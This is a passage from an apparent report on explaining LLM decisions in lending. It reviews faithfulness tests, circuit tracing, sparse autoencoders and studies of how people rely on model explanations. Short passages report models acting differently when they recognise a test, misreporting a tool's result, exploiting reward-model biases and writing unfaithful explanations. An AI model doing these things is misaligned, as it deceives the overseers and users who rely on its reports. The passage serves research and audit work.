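Hint tests are also becoming less informative because newer models are less easily swayed by hints. If only two of 100 answers switch, the score depends on those two explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

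Other tests don't depend on misleading the model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) covers 16 recent models on two tasks, judging whether a review is positive and solving school mathematics problems. Its main test deletes one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checks whether the answer changes. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the answer changed less than 18% of the time. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, depended more on their individual steps. Producing more reasoning text was not enough, since Grok-4 scored lower on the review task in its reasoning mode than without it.

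Deleting one sentence at a time misses anything that the text mentions twice, as it does in a loan file. Judging a film review also takes little reasoning, so it would be odd if every sentence were necessary.

Some other evidence suggests that training models to reason helps. *Lie to Me* describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study tested only one kind of hint, a prompt that invites the model to agree with the user. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning in its latest models, but less of it in the more powerful ones.

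### Predicting the model from its explanations

Mayne and colleagues ask what a reader can learn from a model's explanation. If the explanation describes how the model decides, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model will do in a similar case. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a similar test in which human volunteers make the predictions, but Mayne and colleagues used five other language models instead.

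The researchers took descriptions of people from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The model under test answered a yes-or-no question about one person and explained its answer. A predictor then saw a second person who differed in at most two respects, and guessed the model's answer twice, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

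(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is correct on 80% of similar loan files without the model's paragraph and 86% with it, the paragraph has raised accuracy by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so it scores 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and every model's explanations helped the predictors. The results also held when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation intended for users. Part of the shortfall arose because some models answered the same question differently on different runs, which nobody can predict perfectly. For one of the two models the researchers checked, this inconsistency limited the highest achievable score to 78%.

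Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanation helps more than a sensible explanation from another source. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, including in a family that writes no chain of thought. This is evidence against Sarkar's claim that a model has no special access to its own workings.

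But that advantage is small. GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. In every model family, explanations from other models gave about nine tenths of the benefit. So most of what a reader gains from such an explanation is a reasonable account of why *some* capable model might give this answer.

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that principle.

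That example suggests a hidden bias, but across the income estimates overall, misleading explanations became more likely when a person's education or occupation was changed, not when their sex, race or age was. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts. They caution that they tested yes-or-no questions, that the models had no obvious incentive to hide anything, and that an average result doesn't guarantee how models behave in the worst case. The average also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

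### Tasks that force reasoning into the text

The other argument for chains of thought is based on the network's design. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the network can perform in sequence. An ordinary transformer can exceed that limit only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. If a problem is hard enough, the text should therefore contain some of the intermediate results the model uses to reach its answer.

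In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. It argues that safety analysts may need only enough information to monitor what a model is doing, rather than a record of every step. Its experiments suggest that the chain of thought might provide this information.

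The argument is less reassuring for a lender. If the model has to add up two years of repayments from several bank statements and compare the total with the applicant's income, much of that calculation will probably appear in the text. But a tendency to mark down certain postcodes, which is the kind of influence an auditor wants to find, requires no long calculation and can affect the answer without leaving any trace in the reasoning.

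The argument also depends on models continuing to need the text. Researchers have built experimental models that reason at length in internal numbers instead of words. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models, as Davies and Bearman note.

### Justifying a decision to different people

A bank that sends out model-written reasons should also check whether everyone gets equally good ones. Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk, each in two versions that differed only in signs of the person's sex, race, age or religion, mainly the name. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it. Five models produced 400 pairs of justifications.

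Veldanda reports statistically significant disparities on all eight measures, which include length, tone and reading difficulty. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because the study only tests whether the typical difference within a pair, ignoring direction, is greater than zero. Almost any two texts that aren't identical would pass, even if both were about men of the same age and background. The study has no pairs of names from the same group, which it would have needed to measure how much texts differ when the group stays the same.

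Differences that take direction into account are more useful, because random variation tends to cancel out. Veldanda gives 25 of them, and four are significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Justifications for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and contained about one more distinct reason. Muslim applicants received between one and two fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants, in slightly harder language, but this comes from only 40 pairs. None of the differences by race was significant. The study is therefore a good reason for the bank to check its own letters, although it is weak evidence about what the bank will find.

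For one of the study's measures, Veldanda also had each model justify the opposite decision in the same scenario. Apart from four technical failures, every model supplied a justification. A model that can justify both refusing and approving the same applicant can write unfaithful explanations, with reasons that played no part in the decision. None of the reasons in this experiment could have played a part, since the models hadn't made the decisions.

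### Explaining a separate credit model

Many lenders already use a conventional credit model and might want an LLM only to explain its results. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, tested this on data from LendingClub, an American lender. They used 24 features of past loans to train a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. For each loan, they ranked the features by influence, using coefficients for the regression and SHAP values for XGBoost.

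In one experiment, the prompt contained this ranking and the LLM had to reproduce it. GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so perfectly in 2,999 of 3,000 attempts. In the other attempt, a feature about delinquencies in the past two years became one about the past two months.

In the other experiment the LLMs saw the borrower's details and the predicted risk but no ranking, and had to name the four most influential features. On average they got between 6% and 23% of the four right, depending on the LLM and the credit model. Someone choosing four of the 24 features at random would get 17% right. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the range to 18% to 52%.

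Geng and colleagues think the LLMs relied on general ideas about credit risk. These ideas produce a list that looks sensible to a loan officer but has little to do with the model that made the prediction. The LLMs were explaining another model's output, so the low scores don't measure how well they would explain their own. But a bank that asked an LLM to explain its scorecard's results without supplying the points would risk getting the same kind of list.

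The researchers recommend calculating the scores with an established method and using the LLM to put them into words. This is sensible, although their experiment supports only part of it. The LLMs copied a list of names in order, but the researchers did not test whether the LLMs would keep to the list when writing a paragraph or add a plausible reason of their own.

### Which principles the paragraph meets

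Model-written explanations meet the intelligibility principle more clearly than they meet the other six. They use ordinary words, and they let people ask specific questions, which no table of influence scores allows. For example, a loan applicant could ask why the bank refused 10,000 when it approved 8,000 last year.

The tests measure average faithfulness, so they don't prove that any particular explanation is faithful. An average measured on exam questions is also hard to apply to loan files. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on both the model and the dataset. Even if a bank tested its own model on its own files and found that 7% of the explanations were seriously misleading, about 70 of every 1,000 refused applicants would receive a misleading explanation and have no way to recognize it from the letter.

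The bank can test some of the individual statements in the model's explanation. The 2024 paper uses self-consistency checks, in which a researcher asks the model for an explanation that makes a testable claim and then tests the claim on the same model. If the model's paragraph includes the claim that an income of 45,000 would have led to approval, the bank can change the income in the file, start a new conversation and see whether the answer is "approve". The paper warns that there is no reason to trust freer explanations that can't be checked this way. "Your overall profile indicates elevated risk" is one of these. A bank that wants to use the model's paragraph should test each claim in it and send the applicant only those that pass.

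## Features and circuits inside the network

A bank can change one fact in a loan file, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes. This shows whether the fact mattered, but not how the network processed it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those intermediate steps by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that match a concept such as "late payments", and circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another to produce an output.

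### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

Many individual neurons do not represent a single concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that activates for cities in one text and for dates, people's names or computer code in others. The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a network can represent each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern of values across many neurons. It can represent more concepts than it has neurons because these directions can overlap slightly.

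Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and has to keep track of three facts about an applicant. It could give each fact a pair of values, spaced like three spokes of a wheel:

- Late payment: (1, 0)
- Hospital stay: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Self-employment: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a fact, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that fact's pair, adds the results and treats any negative total as zero. If the file contains only a late payment, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer recovers the fact exactly. If it contains a late payment and a hospital stay, the totals for those two facts are only 0.5 each. If it contains all three facts, the values cancel out and the layer detects none of them. The first neuron responds to all three facts, so a researcher looking only at that neuron couldn't tell which one was present.

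According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, this arrangement works if few concepts are present at once and the network can tolerate some interference. Large networks have much more room to keep directions apart. Two random directions across 4,096 neurons typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the example.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in very small networks. Their best evidence that it also occurs in real networks is that it would explain why researchers find a mixture of clear and confusing neurons in them. They expect superposition to carry over to large models, but are much less certain that the geometry will.

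### Sparse autoencoders

To separate overlapping concepts, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. Let x be the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at a particular layer. The encoder turns x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of E, D, b and c. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimises

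‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the other term is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x from thousands of weak features that people can't interpret.

The penalty also makes features appear weaker than they are. Suppose only one feature is present, with a true strength of 2 and a direction of length 1. The autoencoder minimises (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, it gives the feature a strength of 1.8, and any feature with a true strength below 0.2 disappears. A weak but consistent response to an applicant's postcode could be lost this way. Newer designs reduce this error with JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

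Researchers label each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active and checking which tokens it makes more likely. A language model can also generate labels, and another can test each label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Human labels are still approximate. One feature that they grouped under "Michael Jordan and other celebrities" responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

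The difference between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂ has no label, and losing it can make a model much worse at predicting text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers put an autoencoder with 16 million features inside GPT-4, so that the rest of the network had to work from x̂. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The features therefore left out much of what made GPT-4 better than a weaker model.

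### Tracing a circuit

A feature may be active without affecting the answer, so a list of active features doesn't explain a decision. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed a method for finding out which features influence which:

1. Train a replacement for the network's neurons. Its features take their input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
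2. Fit the replacement to one prompt by copying the original model's attention weights and adding an "error node" wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's.
3. Draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs, and the connections are the influences between them.
4. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output.
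5. Group similar features by hand and label the groups.
6. Test the result by changing those features in the original model.

The replacement in the first step is a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activity it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts what a block of neurons will produce from what goes into it. If xₗ is the input at layer l, the features aₗ and the predicted output ŷₗ are

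aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ D(k→l)aₖ, for every layer k from 1 to l

Training again balances accuracy against sparsity. The best transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active for a typical token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model, run without error nodes, chose the same next token as the original on half the test prompts. This test was fairly demanding because the researchers had left out prompts on which the original was very confident.

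With the error nodes added, the replacement model always gives the same output as the original model on the chosen prompt. This match is not evidence that the graph is right, because the researchers added the error nodes to make up the difference between the two models.

Each connection's strength is its source feature's activity multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature for "high risk" in the loan model might receive three inputs. "Missed payments" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. "Steady job" contributes −0.3, and an error node contributes 0.4. The total is 1.3, and nearly a third of it is unexplained because it comes from the error node.

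Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than errors. Pruning at the default setting cut the graph to 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70.

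*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) illustrates the final test with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

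Lindsey and colleagues hold some of the network's activity fixed when they intervene, so certain internal effects match the graph automatically. A change in the model's answer is therefore better evidence than a change in other features, and they regard it as the most important check.

### Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku

The model's explanations of its own reasoning sometimes don't match its circuits. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the sum while another uses the 6 and 9 to work out that the final digit is 5, and together they produce 95. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one when a user asks how it got the answer. A hint test can only show that an explanation leaves something out, but here the researchers could compare the explanation with part of the actual calculation.

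Researchers gave a language model a hard mathematics problem with a hint about the answer, and found that it worked backwards from the hint to intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. In another study, the model wrote rhyming couplets, and features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", were active before it began the second line. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

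These examples are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases showed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic adds that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

A bank that refuses 1,000 applicants a month would need 3,000 hours to spend three hours analyzing each decision, or about 19 people working full time. At the same 25% success rate, 750 applicants would still have no satisfying explanation. Analyzing a 600-token loan file would probably take longer and succeed less often.

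The graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why, because the method copies the attention weights without explaining them. If an applicant's postcode made a lender's model attend more closely to an old missed payment, the graph could show the missed payment leading to "decline" but omit the postcode's role, which the lender would want to know.

The replacement can also work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. But when they changed the same activity in both models, the gap between the results grew substantially from layer to layer. A graph is therefore a source of hypotheses, and the bank would have to test any part it wanted to rely on.

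### Comparisons with simpler methods

If autoencoder features capture a model's concepts, they should be useful for practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw activity with weights fitted to labelled examples, and it performed almost perfectly even on the unfamiliar prompts.

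A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to lower the priority of such research, though it did not call autoencoders useless.

Wu, Arora and colleagues compared more methods in *AxBench* (2025), using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. One task was to detect whether a passage contained a given concept, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Autoencoder features averaged about 0.70. Subtracting the average activity in passages without the concept from the average in passages with it gave a direction that scored 0.94. The other task, scored out of 2, was to make the model write about a concept. Autoencoders scored about 0.17, and asking for the concept in the prompt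 scored 0.89.

Part of the problem was that suitable features often existed but were not found through their automatic descriptions. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose to about 0.92.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these comparisons involve concepts the researcher already has in mind. An auditor needs a specific suspicion, such as that a loan model responds to religion, before collecting examples and training a probe. An autoencoder might reveal a factor that nobody thought to look for. This is a reasonable argument for using one to generate leads, which the auditor would then check with altered files.

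In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random parameters. An automatic procedure for scoring labels rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Text has a lot of structure, and a random network preserves some of it, so a feature that responds to the word "loan" doesn't show that the model has learned anything about lending.

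*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to other methods, including probes and some causal analyses. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed a dead fish apparently responding to social situations. The remedy is similar to the check Adebayo and colleagues used for saliency maps. Researchers run the whole procedure on a randomised network and discount any finding that also appears there. The Dallas experiment is better supported than a feature label because the researchers predicted and then changed a correct answer that an untrained network could not have given.

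### Turning internal activity into words

More recent methods try to make a network's activity readable without building a graph. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists words that the activity at a given layer tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. For each layer l, they calculate

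Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

where hₗ is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the end of the network. The derivative measures how much a small change in one would alter the other. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all later positions in each text, which separates the model's general tendency to put a concept into words from its use in one particular text. The software then multiplies the current activity by Jₗ, applies the network's usual last step, and ranks every token in the vocabulary.

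When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens listed words including "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers gave the model fabricated search results, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "injection". It also listed "reward" and "bias" in a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit biases in its reward system.

The researchers could change these concepts as well as read them. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still continued the passage in Spanish. The concepts the lens finds seem to matter for answering questions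 and reasoning, while much routine processing happens without them.

That division limits what an auditor can learn. The representations that the lens identifies account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer's activity. If a loan model had learned to mark down certain postcodes, the processing responsible might lie entirely in the remainder. The basic lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results for roughly the first third of the network are mostly uninterpretable. Anthropic commissioned the commentary, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open model.

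Another approach trains a language model to answer questions about a second model's activity. Karvonen and colleagues call such a model an activation oracle. A loan officer could ask it whether the activity contained information about the applicant's address and get a sentence in reply. The reply is much easier to read than a graph, but it can be plausible and wrong, like any other model-written explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that AI agents investigating other models have not clearly done better with activation oracles than agents that only test behaviour.

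### Evidence in system cards

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, and ordinary tests can't settle whether this is happening. Anthropic has used evidence from inside the model to address this problem in its system cards, which are developers' reports on the abilities and risks of new models. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising artificial situations, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Gurnee and colleagues reported a similar effect with the Jacobian lens.

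The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a case in which a tool returned one result and the model reported a different answer that it had already worked out. Anthropic used attribution graphs to investigate where the reported answer came from. This case is closer to the bank's problem, because a bank would want to know if a model looked up an applicant's credit record and then ignored it.

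These investigations show that the methods can be useful before a model's release. But the developer chose the cases, ran the analysis and decided what to publish, and most outsiders can't repeat the work because they lack access to the model's parameters. A system card that reports no internal signs of deception also offers little reassurance, since the methods miss so much.

### Computing cost, labour and completeness

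The computing these methods require is the most tractable obstacle to using them on a large scale. A transcoder needs a lot of computing because every feature has one list of numbers for reading and another for each layer it can write to. Ameisen and colleagues used up to 10 million features for their 18-layer model, with 17 layers in the transcoder. If the features were evenly distributed across those layers, each would write to nine layers on average. If each list hypothetically held 2,000 numbers, the largest transcoder would contain 200 billion numbers to explain a small model.

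The developer does this work once and can then trace many prompts, and others can share the work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for popular open models. Neuronpedia, an online platform for this research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

Each decision explained requires more human labour. AI agents may eventually do much of the labelling and testing, but the bank would then have to check their work. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful explanations so far concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Assessing a loan file with bank statements and letters is a broader task, and its inputs vary.

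The lack of a test for completeness is harder to overcome, because more money or staff wouldn't supply one. A completeness score measures influence within the replacement model and doesn't cover the influences on attention that the method leaves out, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that researchers have found 80% of the reasons for an answer. An auditor who finds no "postcode" feature can't tell whether the model didn't use the postcode, the autoencoder failed to capture it, or somebody mislabelled the feature.

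Researchers may not find the same features twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B with different random starting values. In one comparison, only about 30% of the features matched. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found that several circuits could reproduce the behaviour of the same tiny network, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

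Finding the smallest circuit is also mathematically difficult. A graph of 55 nodes has about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ possible subsets, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 1,100 years. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a faster algorithm could avoid such a search. It proves that many versions of the problem are intractable in the worst case, and that several remain so even if an approximate answer is acceptable.

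Researchers can achieve weaker goals, such as finding a circuit that produces the answer and contains at least one node it needs. Suppose a researcher removes the 55 nodes in a fixed order. The full graph produces the answer and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more node must break it. By repeatedly halving the range, the researcher can find such a point in about six tests. The circuit left just before that point may still contain dozens of nodes it doesn't need. The theorems concern the worst case, so real networks could be easier to analyze. But the theorems do mean that nobody can promise a regulator the minimal circuit for every model and every decision.

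### Monitoring and compliance in finance

Financial firms have been interested in these methods for some time. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) examined which attention heads mattered when GPT-2 Small, an early, very small language model, had to identify possible violations of fair-lending law. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) applied mechanistic interpretability to trading strategies, sentiment analysis, bias and hallucinations.

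Tatsat and Shater followed their 2025 paper with *Beyond the black box* (2026), an article for the trade publication Risk.net, in which they present mechanistic interpretability as a way to identify and locate changes in a model's computations. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) introduce the two as Barclays analysts with a method for monitoring AI.

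Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) are less optimistic in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They compare explanation methods by the audience each one serves, and list researchers as the only audience for mechanistic interpretability. They call it "Immature; not yet a compliance instrument".

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because monitoring a model requires less understanding than explaining one of its decisions. A bank could run 1,000 test files through its model before and after an update and compare the activity of the features linked to missed payments or address. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody knew exactly what it meant. But a refused applicant needs the actual reason for one decision, and a method that gives satisfying insight a quarter of the time can't reliably supply it.

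But internal monitoring has to be better than simply comparing the model's decisions on the same 1,000 files. It would be worth the expense if it detected problems before they showed up in those decisions. It would also have to avoid false alarms, and the low overlap between autoencoders suggests that a bank that trained a new one after each update would see many changes that had nothing to do with the model. If the bank kept the old autoencoder instead, it might misrepresent the updated model.

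A regulator who wants to know whether postcode affects lending can change the postcodes in loan applications and rerun them, without looking inside the network. Internal evidence is more useful when nobody can simply edit the suspected cause, for example when the model may be recognising that it is being audited, or inferring an applicant's ethnicity from dozens of small clues.

According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), regulations set requirements for the result without prescribing a technical method, so a firm could offer such evidence voluntarily. A regulator that accepted it should ask for the intervention tests, the results on a randomised network, the size of the error terms and the number of prompts on which the method failed. For systems that act in several steps, compliance will probably depend more on records of inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes,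 according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Such records would not explain how the loan model reached "decline", but they would show which version of the lending policy it retrieved and whether a loan officer approved the refusal.

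## Whether explanations help the people who read them

To find out whether explanations help people, researchers have to give explanations to people and measure what those people do. Faithfulness checks compare an explanation with the model, so they don't show whether a loan officer who reads the explanation makes better decisions, or whether a refused applicant can spot a mistake in it.

### Measures of usefulness

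The most direct measure is the accuracy of the person and the system together. Researchers compare it with the accuracy of each alone, because if the system does better alone, the person's involvement has made the decisions worse.

A single accuracy figure can hide a problem, so researchers also measure overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance, which means rejecting a right one. Suppose a bank has 100 loan files for which it knows the right decision, and its model is right about 80 of them:

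| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that officers accept | 76 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers accept | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Right decisions overall | 81 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

With explanations, the officers make one more correct decision overall, but they catch only two of the model's 20 mistakes instead of five. If the bank employs them to catch mistakes, the explanations have made them worse at their job.

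Researchers also test whether a reader can predict what the system will do with a new input. Mayne and colleagues ran this kind of test with language models as the readers. Being able to predict the system's behavior matters most to an auditor, or to an applicant who wants to know how the system would respond to a corrected file. A reader who can do this may still not notice when the system is wrong.

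### Experiments from 2021

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. Its 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw how the model calculated its price and others saw only the result. People who saw a two-feature calculation predicted the model's output better but did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw the calculation were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A bank that switches to an interpretable scorecard therefore still has to test whether it helps loan officers.

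In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues paired people with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The tasks were judging whether reviews were positive and answering law-school admission questions. The AI's help improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

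Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), some of the 199 participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

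### Explanations, sources and contradictions

LLMs usually justify their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Nine participants thought the replies explained, at least partly faithfully, how ChatGPT had reached its answer.

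The researchers then gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half the replies were wrong, though participants did not know this. Some replies included an explanation, some included links to three sources, and some included both. The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were right.

| What the reply contained | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
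|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Without sources, participants rated how well the explanations justified the answers at an average of 5.5 out of 7, for both right and wrong answers. Explanations of wrong answers also made people more confident and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

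The best design depends on how often the system is right. Based on these figures, people give the most right answers with sources alone if the system is right less than about 57% of the time, and with sources plus an explanation if it is right more often. With a system that is right 90% of the time, people would give 74% right answers with the combination and 69% with sources alone, assuming they behaved the same way as with a less accurate system. Kim and colleagues leave open whether they would. People who accepted every answer from that system would be right 90% of the time, so neither design would make people a useful check overall.

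That comparison is probably too harsh on loan officers. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, whereas a loan officer knows something about lending and has the applicant's file.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's replies put the share of South Americans who live in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the self-contradictory replies 70% of the time, and with the other wrong replies that included explanations 83% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, but their evidence comes from only three questions.

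### Length and stated confidence

Explanations could also help people judge how much to trust each answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read an LLM's answer and explanation and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities.

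One comparison concerned calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches results. The researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated

Σ (answers in the group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a loan officer is 90% confident about 60 recommendations, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident about another 40, of which 60% are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of recommendations in each group, or 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. People's calibration errors were much larger than the models', and on multiple-choice questions they mostly came from believing the LLM too readily.

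The other comparison was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and their readers scored about 0.6. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the LLMs to write explanations of different lengths and to state that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

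The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the stated certainty matched the model's actual confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate because they didn't know enough to correct the LLM. Across these experiments, when people rejected the LLM's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of those same questions.

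A loan officer who receives a warning can reread the bank statements, so accurate reports of confidence may be more useful in lending than they were in this experiment.

### Explanations for false claims

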